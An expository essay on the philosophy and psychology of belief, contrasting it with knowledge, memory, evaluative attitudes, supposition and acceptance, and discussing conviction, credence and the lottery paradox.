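# How belief differs from knowledge, memory and attitudes

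## What a belief is and which marks are said to set it apart

A belief is the state of taking something to be true. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is mistaken if there is none. Most beliefs are this ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes among its examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. In everyday English, "I believe that" can signal deep, faith-like conviction or uncertainty, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. Researchers who study belief mostly use the word for the state of taking something to be true, without implying either, and whether or not the person is thinking about the matter at the time.

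Belief is closely related to knowledge, memory and attitudes. The same person may know that there is beer in the fridge, remember putting it there, and like beer. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed marks that separate belief from these other states, such as how firmly a person holds something, whether it concerns her, and whether it involves judging anything good or bad. Some of these marks distinguish belief better than others, and we need a fairly exact idea of belief to see which.

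### The role a belief plays

Most philosophers classify belief as a *propositional attitude*, which is a mental stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses; the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to her fridge for a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, but she could also have hoped, doubted or imagined that there was. Each would be a different attitude towards the same proposition. In *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer distinguish believing from other attitudes by its presumption that the proposition is true.

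Defining belief as presuming something true explains little, since presuming something true sounds a lot like believing it. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists are therefore *functionalists* about belief: they identify it by what causes it and what it causes, much as one identifies a hard drive by what it does for a computer, whatever it is made of. Evidence usually produces a belief. Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge because she saw the bottles last night or her flatmate told her about them. She can then take this as given in her reasoning and conclude that she needn't go to the shop before friends come over. The belief also combines with a desire to produce action, so if she wants a beer, she walks to the fridge. Hope plays a different role. Sydney can hope for beer without any evidence, and hope alone wouldn't be a good reason to cross it off the shopping list.

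Beliefs typically have these marks, but not always. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet they may go on living with the supposed impostor and make little effort to find the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that the delusion isn't a belief, because it doesn't drive action the way beliefs do. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count it as a belief or as something in between. Certain religious and political convictions are also hard to classify, because evidence hardly seems to change them.

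Functionalists also disagree about where the description of belief's role should come from. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, describe two camps. Common-sense functionalists define belief by platitudes that everybody knows, such as that a person who sees an elephant grazing in front of her will believe an elephant is there. Psychofunctionalists treat belief the way chemists treat gold. People use everyday properties to identify it, and research then discovers what it is. On this second approach, a mark could be part of everyone's idea of belief and still not be true of the state itself.

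Research of this kind often changes what people believe while holding the facts fixed. Porot and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which smokers smoked cigarettes with or without nicotine and held true or false beliefs about which they had. The ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards, was as active in smokers who wrongly believed their cigarettes contained nicotine as in those who rightly believed it. It was less active in smokers who got nicotine but believed they hadn't. The belief therefore had its own effect on brain activity, whether or not it was true.

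### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

While Sydney is at work thinking about invoices, she still believes that there is beer in the fridge. Philosophers call this a *standing* belief. It becomes *occurrent* when the thought comes to mind, until she thinks about something else. At any moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing. People also have *tacit* or *implicit* beliefs, which they have never considered. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than four thousand. A common suggestion is that tacit beliefs follow quickly from something the person believes explicitly.

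*Representationalists* hold that while Sydney is thinking about invoices, her belief that there is beer in the fridge is a stored inner representation with that content, ready for use in reasoning and planning. They sometimes speak metaphorically of a "belief box". On this view, a belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves the representation from memory. *Dispositionalists* hold that the belief is just a pattern in how Sydney is inclined to act and react, whatever goes on inside her head. In Sommer and colleagues' examples, she would look in the fridge when thirsty, offer beer to visitors and leave beer off the shopping list. She would also be surprised to find no beer in the fridge.

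Dispositionalists face the objection that behaviour depends on more than any one belief. If Sydney detests beer, she will walk past the fridge even though she believes there is beer in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. He argued that any list of the behaviour that goes with a belief has to mention the person's other beliefs and desires, so the list can't reduce belief to behaviour. Many recent dispositionalists have given up on the reduction. They also count private reactions, such as felt surprise and silent inner speech, among the dispositions. Someone in Moscow in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong but never said so can then still count as believing it.

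Representationalists have trouble with the planets example, because it is implausible that the mind stores a separate representation for every number above eight. They can reply that tacit beliefs follow from stored ones. But if they grant a belief wherever there is a belief-like pattern of behaviour, even without a stored representation, they have more or less become dispositionalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that most philosophers of mind nevertheless accept most of the representational picture. The choice between the two views also affects how belief compares with related states. If a standing belief is a stored representation that one can retrieve, it is hard to see how it differs from a remembered fact.

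### Memory, knowledge and attitudes

In *A cognitive account of belief*, Connors and Halligan (2015) give a short, explicit list of how belief differs from memory, knowledge and attitudes. The two psychologists were mainly interested in delusions, which psychiatrists treat as false beliefs, and they argued that nobody can fully explain delusions without first saying what a belief is. They define belief as the mental acceptance of an idea as true, or conviction that it is true.

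Connors and Halligan say that memory concerns the past, while a belief can also concern the present and the future. This works well for memories of events. Sydney can believe that Friday's party will be good, but she can't recall the party because it hasn't happened. It works less well for memories of facts, since she can remember that the party is on Friday. Connors and Halligan expect *semantic memory*, or memory for meaning, to have a lot in common with belief. They add that people don't believe everything they remember, since someone may recall an event and recognise that it could not have happened.

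Connors and Halligan also contrast belief with knowledge, writing that people by definition hold beliefs with conviction and regard them as true. But on the traditional philosophical analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Although Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, most later accounts still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. If it is, then anything true of all beliefs by definition is also true of knowledge and can't distinguish the two. The contrast makes more sense if "knowledge" means information that a person has stored, as when an atheist knows a good deal of theology.

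In their view, beliefs also typically have a large self-referential element, which knowledge may lack. It isn't obvious what this means, since Sydney's belief about the fridge isn't about Sydney. Connors and Halligan also later list personal reference among the things that vary from belief to belief, from "I am unique" at one end to beliefs about all people equally at the other. The idea may owe something to research on delusions. Pechey's doctoral thesis at Cardiff, *The Nature of Delusion and Delusion-Like Belief* (2010), cites a clinical study in which only 4 of 55 patients had delusions that didn't directly involve themselves. But delusions are probably more often about the self than other beliefs are. *Pathways and crossroads to creditions*, a retrospective on research into the process of believing, still goes further than Connors and Halligan. It separates belief from knowledge by its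 "subjective meaning" and gives emotional valuation a central place.

That last claim is in tension with the remaining contrast, between belief and attitudes, and the word "attitude" has two meanings. In philosophy an attitude is any mental stance towards a proposition, and belief is the standard example. In social psychology an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of an object, such as Sydney's liking for beer; *evaluative attitude* is a clearer name for it. Connors and Halligan use the second sense. They say that evaluative attitudes must contain an evaluation, whereas beliefs need not. A belief can still have an evaluation as its content, for example that beer is good, and they allow that such beliefs may provide a framework for evaluative attitudes. Social psychologists have also traditionally written "attitude" where other people would write "belief", as the Open Encyclopedia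 of Cognitive Science notes, so an old paper on "attitude change" may well be about beliefs.

In all three cases, Connors and Halligan expect considerable overlap with belief, and perhaps shared underpinnings. Seitz, Angel and Paloutzian (2023) tie belief more closely to memory in *Bridging the Gap Between Believing and Memory Functions*. In their account, semantic memory stores the verbal descriptions of what a person believes.

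Conviction raises a more serious problem than overlap. Connors and Halligan make conviction part of what a belief is, but also include it in a list of ten respects in which beliefs differ from one another. They write that people hold beliefs about basic physical laws firmly and beliefs about unfamiliar topics with relative uncertainty, and that conviction in a single belief may fluctuate over time. Sommer and colleagues also treat conviction as something that varies. Yet a belief held with relative uncertainty is hardly a conviction in the ordinary sense. One could reply that the definition requires only a minimum level of conviction, with variation above it, but then someone has to specify that minimum, perhaps as a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

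A better repair is to separate two things that "conviction" covers, which are taking the proposition to be true, so that one is mistaken if it is false, and how firmly one does so. The definition of belief can include the first and let the second vary. Tacit beliefs favour this reading, since hardly anyone who believes that there are fewer than four thousand planets has ever felt convinced of it. But writers on belief often don't separate the two. *Belief beyond reason*, a paper on the theory of knowledge, says that on the minimal view belief is "firm commitment" to the truth of its content, and the word "firm" reintroduces the ambiguity.

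### What people say a belief is

Connors and Halligan rely on a survey for the everyday idea of belief. In *Exploring the Folk Understanding of Belief*, Pechey and Halligan (2012) asked a stratified sample of 1,000 people in Britain to rate how well 14 descriptions fitted the word. Between 79% and 90% endorsed each description, and Pechey and Halligan concluded that most of the population shares a common idea of belief.

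Pechey's thesis reports what is evidently the same survey in more detail. Interviewers telephoned 1,000 adults and asked whether beliefs had each of 14 features "not at all", "partly" or "totally". "Partly" counted as an endorsement, which makes the high figures less impressive. The most widely endorsed feature was being part of one's "personal core values" (90%), followed by being "a strongly held conviction" (89%) and being a personal interpretation of events or the world (88%). Of the respondents, 81.8% endorsed "more than memories or facts", and the fewest endorsed relative permanence. Only 49% endorsed all 14 features.

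Oddly, "right and/or true" got only 81%, well below conviction, although taking something to be true is the one mark of belief that nearly every philosopher would insist on. The wording may explain this. Asked to what extent beliefs *are* true, a sensible person might judge other people's accuracy and answer that many aren't, while still thinking that all believers take their own beliefs to be true.

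Pechey also looked for a common factor behind the answers by running a principal components analysis on each half of the sample. A single component accounted for 36.2% of the variation in one half and 34.5% in the other. The features most closely tied to it included shaping attitudes and decisions, influencing behaviour and belonging to one's core values. Conviction was weakly tied to it (loadings of 0.43 and 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect tie), and personal interpretation had the weakest tie of all. This may be partly because so many people endorsed both, which leaves little variation to analyse. Still, the result doesn't support treating conviction as the core of the everyday concept. The features most closely tied to the component are mostly about what beliefs do, which roughly fits a functionalist view.

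The survey can't show much about what sets belief apart. Pechey acknowledges that the list would have been better with some features that nobody expects a belief to have. Without them, it is hard to know how readily the respondents would have agreed to anything. She also didn't ask the same 14 questions about knowledge or memory. In a second study, of 166 psychology students, she compared the word "believe" with "think" and "feel". The students rated "believe" as the strongest endorsement, at 4.05 out of 5, against 3.65 for "think" and 3.44 for "feel". But when they responded to 37 actual statements, 62% of the questions received the same answer for all three words. Asked about significant human-caused global warming, 94.5% said they thought it, 87.8% believed it and 65.2% felt it. Psychologists often ignore such differences in their questionnaires. *Emotion beliefs*, a review of scales that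 measure people's beliefs about emotions, found that respondents report what they think or feel on some scales and how far they agree on others.

With "open" wherever writers disagree or the answer turns on a choice of definition, the marks line up like this:

| State | Takes its content to be true | Requires conviction | Refers to the self | Limited to the past | Requires an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
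| Belief | Yes | Open | Open | No | Open |
| Knowledge | Yes, on the traditional analysis | Open | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Memory of events | Usually | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory of facts | Open | Open | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Evaluative attitude | Open | Open | Open | No | Yes |

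## Taking something to be true: belief, supposition, pretence and acceptance

Sydney believes there is beer in her fridge. She can also suppose there is none, to work out what she would offer her friends instead, without contradicting herself. So having a proposition in mind is not enough for believing it, at least if people can understand a claim without believing it, which some psychologists dispute.

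It is tempting to say that a believer treats the proposition as true and that someone who merely supposes it doesn't. But supposing something also means treating it as true, for a while. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, lists suppositions, pretences and entertained thoughts as cognitive attitudes other than belief. In an earlier draft of that paper, Helton explains that all cognitive attitudes treat some state of affairs as obtaining, whereas desires treat it as something to bring about. Her examples show how much like belief the others can be. A geometry student supposes that there is a triangle with four sides and draws conclusions from this until she reaches a contradiction. Someone who is pretending to be an elephant waves an imaginary trunk and walks slowly and clumsily. The supposition feeds into reasoning, and the pretence seems to guide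 action. (One could object that what really moves the pretend elephant is a desire to imitate elephants plus some ordinary beliefs about how they walk.)

Unlike a false supposition or pretence, a false belief is a mistake. The student supposing something false about triangles and the girl pretending to be an elephant would be mistaken only if they believed these things. Philosophers say that truth is belief's *standard of correctness*, meaning that a belief is correct if its content is true and incorrect if it is false. A supposition can be faulted for being useless or boring, but not for being false.

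A belief is wrong if it is false. This standard separates belief from supposition and pretence, but not from guessing. A guess is also wrong if it is false, and someone can guess that a jar holds 400 sweets without believing it.

### A norm, an aim or a function

Philosophers disagree about what holds beliefs to this standard. Some think it is a norm, a rule about what people ought to believe. On this view, Sydney ought to believe that there is beer in the fridge only if there is. The norm is stated with "only if" because a norm to believe everything true would require people to believe endless trivia, and would sometimes be impossible to obey. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi gave an example of the second problem in 2007, the proposition that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining. This may well be true, but it becomes false as soon as somebody believes it.

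Others say that believers aim at the truth. That fits a detective, but people also have beliefs about things they would rather not know. In Thomas Kelly's example, a stranger in a queue blurts out the ending of a film. Someone who wanted to be surprised believes the stranger anyway, and her belief is correct or incorrect even though she was trying to avoid having one. David Owens added that people can trade one aim off against another. A quiz contestant who wants to answer correctly but also finish quickly can decide to guess, but Sydney can't compromise between having an accurate belief about the fridge and the pleasure of believing something nicer.

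A third group holds that the function of the mind's belief-forming system is to track the truth, much as the heart's function is to pump blood, whatever the person wants or ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of view with Fred Dretske's example of marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets lead the bacteria down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The magnets can therefore be said to have the function of indicating where the safe water is. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up towards the surface because its magnets indicate the wrong direction. Dretske didn't think that bacteria have beliefs, since he thought belief required a network of such systems, acquired partly through learning. But the example shows that error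 is possible without anyone having an aim or an obligation, which makes this reading the easiest to extend to animals and perhaps to language models.

Appealing to functions is problematic because a system can have several. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett argued in 2009 that evolution may have favoured mildly inflated beliefs about oneself, even though they are false. Such a belief would breach the norm of truth, but it might still do what evolution selected it to do, and the believer might be quite happy with it.

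### Transparency

Gareth Evans observed in a 1982 book that people answer the question of whether they believe something by considering whether it is so. If you ask Sydney whether she believes there will be a third world war, she will think about armies and treaties rather than search her own mind. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because one looks through the question about belief to the question about the world.

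Evans was interested in how people know their own minds. Nishi Shah and David Velleman, in 2005, looked at the closely related question of whether *to* believe something, and argued from it to the truth standard. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a person asks herself whether to believe a proposition, the question immediately gives way to whether the proposition is true.
2. Nothing like this happens when she asks herself whether to suppose or imagine it. She can settle that by considering what would be useful or fun.
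3. A mere tendency of beliefs to follow the evidence can't explain the difference. Wishes influence beliefs too, as wishful thinking shows, yet a person who is consciously making up her mind can't count the pleasantness of a belief as a reason for it.
4. The best explanation is that thinking of a state as a belief already involves holding it to the standard of being correct only if it is true.
5. So the truth standard is part of the concept of belief.

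People who prefer to speak of aims can challenge the fourth step. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied in 2006 that someone who asks herself whether to believe a proposition is already trying to find out whether it is true, so her aim explains the transparency without a norm.

The first step is a psychological claim, and there is some evidence against it. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) describe research by Corey Cusimano and Lombrozo on beliefs about friends. Many participants thought that a character should adopt the more loyal belief even when the evidence favoured another. Shah and Velleman could reply that recommending a loyal belief to somebody else is much easier than adopting one while looking at the evidence oneself. That seems right, but Vesga and colleagues also cite later work in which people condoned moral influences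 on their own beliefs. Still, condoning such an influence is not the same as deliberating with it, so the evidence weakens the first step without refuting it.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that there is something absurd about saying "It is raining but I do not believe it". The sentence isn't a contradiction. "It is raining but she does not believe it" is perfectly ordinary, and so is "It was raining but I did not believe it". One can even say "Suppose that it is raining and I do not believe it", which is a sensible thought for somebody deciding whether to check the forecast. The absurdity only appears when a person asserts it of herself in the present. One can turn this into an argument as well:

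1. "It is raining but I do not believe it" could be true of anyone, because plenty of rain falls without her noticing. So the absurdity doesn't come from the situation that the sentence describes.
2. It is just as absurd as a silent thought. So it doesn't come only from misleading a listener.
3. Anyone who believed the whole sentence would believe, among other things, that it is raining. "I do not believe it" would then be false. So the belief would be false whenever anyone held it.
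4. Guaranteed falsehood isn't a fault in every attitude. A person can imagine that it is raining and that she is not imagining anything. What she imagines is bound to be false, and there is nothing wrong with that.
5. So the absurdity comes from combining guaranteed falsehood with an attitude for which falsehood is a fault, and belief is such an attitude.

If B*p* stands for "I believe that *p*", the third step goes from B(*p* and not-B*p*) to B*p*, which contradicts not-B*p*. This step assumes that someone who believes "*p* and *q*" also believes *p*, which is hard to deny when the sentence is this short. The truth standard is used only in the fourth step, which doesn't help to decide between norms, aims and functions because each could make falsehood a fault.

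Self-deception is a hard case for both arguments. Helton describes a man who believes his husband is cheating on him but can't admit it to himself. He sincerely says that his husband is faithful, but he feels sad whenever his husband calls to say he will be working late, and asks him more questions than usual. If this man asks himself whether he believes his husband is cheating, he will consider whether it is so, answer no, and be wrong about his own belief. If a therapist then convinced him that he has the belief, he might say, "I believe he's cheating on me, but he isn't." This is strange but makes sense, because he is reporting on himself much as he would report on someone else. Transparency and Moore's paradox therefore seem to hold only for beliefs that a person has made up her own mind about, and people may have beliefs of other kinds.

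### Believing at will

Imagine someone offers Sydney a million pounds to believe that there is no beer in the fridge. She can't simply do it, though she could easily suppose it. She could, however, pour the beer down the sink and would then believe it within a minute. Following William Alston's classification, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) separates methods like this from *direct control*, the ability to bring something about "just like that", as most people can call up an image of a pine tree. Most of the dispute is about direct control, since hardly anyone denies that people have indirect influence over their beliefs. They choose what to read and whom to spend time with, and Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to attend mass and take holy water.

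Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that our lack of direct control over belief isn't merely a limitation of human psychology. Most people can't blush at will either, but it wouldn't be astonishing if someone could. Belief is different. If Sydney could believe things at will, she could believe them whether or not they were true, and she would know this. Suppose she knowingly wills herself into believing that the fridge is empty. She then knows that she would be in this state whatever was in the fridge. She therefore can't take it as representing how the fridge is, so it is hard to see why anyone should call it a belief.

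The fourteenth-century English Dominican Robert Holcot had similarly argued that nobody can believe a proposition unless it appears true to him, and that nobody can make things appear just as he likes. Thomas Aquinas had given the will a role in belief when the evidence is evenly balanced, but Holcot denied that it has one and thought that people have to suspend judgement in such cases.

Williams's argument depends on Sydney knowing what she has done. Jonathan Bennett imagined a community, the Credamites, who can acquire beliefs at will but immediately forget having done so. Nothing about them is obviously incoherent, so the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can knowingly believe something at will regardless of its truth. This is still enough to separate belief from supposition. It also helps with the guess about the jar of sweets, because one can knowingly pick a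 number just to have an answer.

### Acceptance and the lawyer

People nevertheless talk about deciding to believe things. Several philosophers think these people are often describing *acceptance*, which is treating a proposition as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes acceptance as an action or something like one, and mentions politeness and high stakes as reasons for it.

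L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in a 1992 book. In his account, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers the matter. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do. Acceptance is therefore voluntary in a way that belief is not. Accepting something also commits a person to whatever she can see follows from it, whereas she may believe two things without believing their obvious consequence. In a paper of the same year, Michael Bratman emphasised that acceptance can be limited to a context. Someone planning building work may assume that every cost will come in at the top of the contractor's estimate, because he can't afford to run out of money. If somebody offered him a bet on the actual total, he would drop that assumption, even though his belief about the cost had not changed.

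Suppose a lawyer thinks it about 80% likely that her client stole the money from the office safe, but accepts for the purposes of the trial that he is innocent. She reasons that if he didn't take the money, somebody else must have opened the safe, so she asks for a list of everyone with a key. She also plans her questions to witnesses around his innocence. In court she thinks and acts much as she would if she believed he was innocent.

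Outside court, however, the lawyer wouldn't let her client look after her savings. If new evidence against him emerges during the trial, her estimate of the probability that he is guilty may rise from 80% to 95%, but she goes on accepting his innocence because she still has to defend him. She stops accepting it when the trial ends because she no longer needs to. If he confesses to her afterwards, she isn't surprised, and it would be odd to tell her she had been mistaken about his innocence.

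If believing something were just acting as if it were true in a given situation, the lawyer would believe in her client's innocence whenever she defended him in court. A dispositionalist therefore has to look at how she acts and reacts across her whole life, including whether a confession would surprise her. Acceptance can still turn into belief, and a lawyer who spends months arguing that a man is innocent may well gradually come to believe it.

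### Religious and political belief

Religious convictions are harder to classify, because people profess them sincerely but may hold on to them whatever the evidence. Neil Van Leeuwen thinks that many of them are *religious credences* rather than ordinary beliefs, which he calls *factual beliefs*. He doesn't use "credence" here to mean a degree of belief.

In a commentary on Helton's draft, Van Leeuwen gives the example of two people in September 1977, a month after Elvis Presley died. Sam missed the news, so she still takes him to be alive and plans to look up his concert dates. Terry heard the news, rejected it, decided to "believe" that Elvis was still alive, and set up a shrine to him. Everyone would say that both believe he is alive. But Sam would stop believing it as soon as she saw a newspaper, while more evidence of his death might only make Terry more devoted. In a 2014 paper, Van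 Leeuwen wrote that factual beliefs guide people in every setting, whereas religious credences guide them mainly in particular ones, such as worship.

Religious credence, like the lawyer's acceptance, is partly voluntary and tied to a setting. Unlike the lawyer, Terry identifies with her credence and would be offended to hear that she was only going along with it. Whether it meets the truth standard depends on whether we read that standard as a norm or a function. If it is a norm, Terry may have a belief that she ought to give up. If it is a function, and the function of her state is to express devotion, then the falsity of "Elvis is alive" isn't a malfunction and her state looks less like a belief. Van Leeuwen treats the use of the word "belief" as a question of terminology, but he insists that Sam and Terry are in different kinds of psychological state.

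Vesga and colleagues imagine Jane, who has studied American politics and believes that a Republican will win the next election, and Jack, who believes the same thing because of his political identity and what the belief shows his friends about him. They call Jane's belief *epistemic*, meaning that it mainly serves to represent the world accurately, and Jack's *nonepistemic*. In three experiments with more than 1,800 American adults in total, they tested whether ordinary people draw this distinction.

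In the first, 383 participants each read one of eight short stories. In one pair of stories, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity, and ends up with the view that John didn't. In one version, he doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and strong evidence would change his mind. In the other, he wants to be loyal and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even if he saw strong evidence. When the belief rested on loyalty or something similar, the odds that participants preferred "believes" to "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high. The odds that they said the character "decided to believe" it, rather than "decided whether to believe" it, were about 2.7 times as high. The odds that they said the character simply believed it, rather than describing the belief as a probability, were about 1.7 times as high. Participants judged the characters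 in the two versions about equally certain, so certainty doesn't explain these differences.

The second experiment worked in the opposite direction. The 723 participants read about two people, Alex and Blaine, who agreed on a claim (for example, that there is alien life on Earth) but worded their agreement differently. Participants then judged which of the two would change their mind if shown contrary evidence, which had followed the evidence, and which cared more about having accurate beliefs. The scale ran from −3 to 3, and a positive number means they picked the person whose wording comes first in the table. The figures are adjusted for how certain the two people seemed.

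| Wording | Would change their mind | Followed the evidence | Cares about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a 98% chance that…" / flat statement | 1.28 | 1.74 | 1.44 |
| "I decided whether to believe…" / "I decided to believe…" | 1.52 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| "I think…" / "I believe…" | 1.49 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

All nine results are in the direction Vesga and colleagues predicted. But the questions told participants that one of the two people cared about evidence and the other didn't, and asked which was which. People can make a reasonable guess when given the distinction, so these results don't show that they would have drawn it unprompted.

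In the third experiment, 740 participants predicted who had either donated $1,000 anonymously to research on threats from alien life or become a spokesperson for a club of alien enthusiasts. The donation only makes sense if there is alien life, while the club role can signal loyalty whether or not alien life exists. Participants were more inclined to attribute the donation than the club role to the person who had said "I think" or given a probability, by 0.57 to 0.91 of a point depending on the wording. Even so, they expected the person who had used wording like "I believe" to do both things. Vesga and colleagues attribute this to that person seeming more certain.

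These effects are fairly small, and Vesga and colleagues suggest that they would have been larger if the experiments had let the content of the beliefs vary. They cite an earlier study by Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues in which some characters rejected aspirin because it had never worked for them and others because their church taught that prayer cures illness. Participants chose "thinks" 62% of the time in matter-of-fact stories and "believes" 74% of the time in religious ones. All of this evidence concerns how people describe minds, so, as Vesga and colleagues say, it gives only indirect support to the idea that minds contain two kinds of belief.

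### The masking reply

Another possible explanation is that Terry has an ordinary belief, but something is stopping it from responding to evidence. Thick padding can keep a fragile glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile, and philosophers say that the padding *masks* its fragility. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores defends the view that anyone who believes something must have the capacity to update it rationally in response to evidence, even if they don't always use that capacity. Strong emotion or a threat to one's identity could mask it, making a religious or political belief look immune to evidence when it isn't.

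Helton argues for a similar requirement in two steps. Someone with strong enough evidence against one of her beliefs is rationally obliged to revise it. But nobody can be rationally obliged to revise a state that she is psychologically unable to revise, just as nobody has a duty to jump a mile-wide chasm. So if she can't revise the state, it isn't a belief. Many stubborn states still count as beliefs under this requirement, but some don't. Suppose someone takes a leap of faith and, given her psychology, no evidence could ever change her mind. In Helton's view, she doesn't believe that God exists, even if she prays daily and sincerely says that he does. On the clearest cases of unyielding religious conviction, then, Helton's view is close to Van Leeuwen's.

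Van Leeuwen agrees with much of this but not with the argument. He compares it to a couple who insist that their dog ought to come when called and conclude that she must be able to, when they should first find out what she can do. Helton partly concedes the point in her published paper. She considers a parallel argument from the norm that people ought to *form* beliefs on good evidence, and rejects that norm because, given certain findings in psychology, it might imply that humans have no beliefs. If psychological facts can overturn that norm, they could presumably overturn the norm of revision too. She answers that people evidently can revise most of their views. In one experiment, people moderated their opinions on drugs that enhance mental performance after researchers encouraged them to read an opposing argument.

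Vesga and colleagues object instead that a mask is an interference, whereas many people regard loyalty or moral value as a good reason for a belief. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people can approve of something that interferes with a capacity, as they approve of padding around a glass. Adam's story fits the masking account rather well, since he "would have trouble accepting" his friend's guilt, which sounds like interference. Vesga and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design their experiments to decide between the two explanations.

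A way of removing the supposed mask would decide between the two accounts. The masking account predicts that Terry would give up her view if she could consider the evidence without her devotion to Elvis, while Van Leeuwen's account gives no reason to expect this. Without such a test, defenders of masking can always attribute a failure to revise to some mask. The experiment on performance-enhancing drugs comes close to such a test, but few people build their lives around that issue. Helton points out that, for convictions with strong emotions behind them, there are practical and ethical obstacles to separating the conviction from the feeling to see whether the conviction survives.

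## How sure a believer has to be

Sydney believes that there is beer in her fridge, but she wouldn't bet her flat on it, since her flatmate may have drunk it. She is much surer of her own name. People can apparently take something to be true and still leave some room for doubt. Philosophers disagree about how much doubt a believer can have, and the word "conviction" makes the disagreement harder to follow because it covers several things, and a person can have one without the others.

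### What "conviction" can mean

Conviction can mean credence, or degree of belief, which runs from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If Sydney's credence that there is beer in the fridge is 0.9, she would, roughly speaking, pay up to 90p for a bet that returns £1 if the beer is there.

Being sure can also mean feeling certain. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon. A typical visitor knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says that it will hold her, yet she trembles, sweats and wants to get across quickly. Her credence that the bridge will hold is presumably close to 1, but she doesn't feel sure. (One could object that she does feel sure and is simply afraid.) Déjà vu is the opposite case. Someone walking into a hotel for the first time may have a strong feeling that she has been there before,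 while knowing that she hasn't.

A person can be highly confident of something without resisting counter-evidence. Someone with one of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery has a credence of 0.999 that it will lose, but she would change her mind as soon as she saw her number in the results. People can give up a belief even more easily than that. *Knowledge Requires Belief* (Baumann 2019) adapts the example of Jones, who has bet a lot of money on a racehorse and missed the race. By 9.22 the evidence has persuaded him, reluctantly, that the horse has lost. At 9.24 he sees a friend who also backed it and doesn't look disappointed, and at 9.25 he suspends judgement. Baumann thinks that Jones did believe at 9.22 that his horse had lost, although not very strongly.

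Resistance can also be high when credence isn't. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads has a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads. Ten heads in a row would hardly change her credence, since they would raise the proportion of heads only to about 0.5005. Her credence is resistant because she already has so much evidence, not because she is stubborn.

Finally, conviction can mean that something matters to a person, however confident they are of it. Most people are almost certain that there are fewer than four thousand planets in the solar system, but they don't care. A priest in a crisis of faith may think God's existence only slightly more likely than not, even though he has built his life around it. Importance may well cause resistance to changing one's mind, as people often suspect of moral convictions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes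 a theory on which people distort evidence to protect the beliefs they identify with most, such as that they are good or clever. But the claim that importance causes resistance would be trivial if the two were the same thing.

### The threshold view and the lottery

Most attempts to say how sure a believer has to be are about credence. The simplest is the *threshold view*, which philosophers also call Lockean, after John Locke. On this view, to believe a proposition *p* is to have a credence in *p* above some value *t*:

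Believes(*p*) if and only if Cr(*p*) > *t*

The threshold can be vague, and it may vary with context. Baumann suggests that a person needs more conviction to count as believing religious doctrines when a sect is considering her for its inner circle than when she is filling in a consumer survey.

The best-known problem for the view involves lotteries, and the classic discussion is Henry Kyburg's from 1961. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and Sydney is thinking about a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win.

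1. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 999/1,000, or 0.999. This is above 0.99, so she believes that ticket 1 will lose.
2. The same goes for every other ticket.
3. Beliefs combine, in the sense that someone who believes *p* and believes *q* should also believe "*p* and *q*".
4. So she should believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
5. But she is certain that one of them will win.

Sydney has made no obvious mistake, yet she should apparently believe a contradiction. The threshold view and the third step conflict as early as the tenth ticket. Sydney's credence that the first *k* tickets will all lose is 1 − *k*/1,000. For nine tickets this is 0.991, but for ten it is 0.99, which is no longer above the threshold. On the threshold view, then, she believes of each of the first ten tickets that it will lose but doesn't believe that all ten will. Raising the threshold doesn't help unless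 it reaches 1, because any lower threshold *t* has the same problem in a lottery of more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets. The problem arises with 101 tickets for a threshold of 0.99 and with 10,001 for a threshold of 0.9999.

Kyburg gave up the rule that beliefs combine. This is less drastic than it sounds, because small risks of error add up. Suppose a historian's book makes 500 claims and she has a credence of 0.995 in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 8%. She'd be sensible to believe each claim and also believe that the book contains a mistake, and authors often say something like this in a preface. But much ordinary reasoning uses several beliefs at once, and it is very odd to say that someone believes it will rain today and believes it will rain tomorrow, but doesn't believe it will rain on both days. Kyburg can explain why the rule usually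 seems fine, since combining two or three very probable premises lowers the probability only slightly. However, people who rely on a long chain of premises would need to keep track of the accumulated risk.

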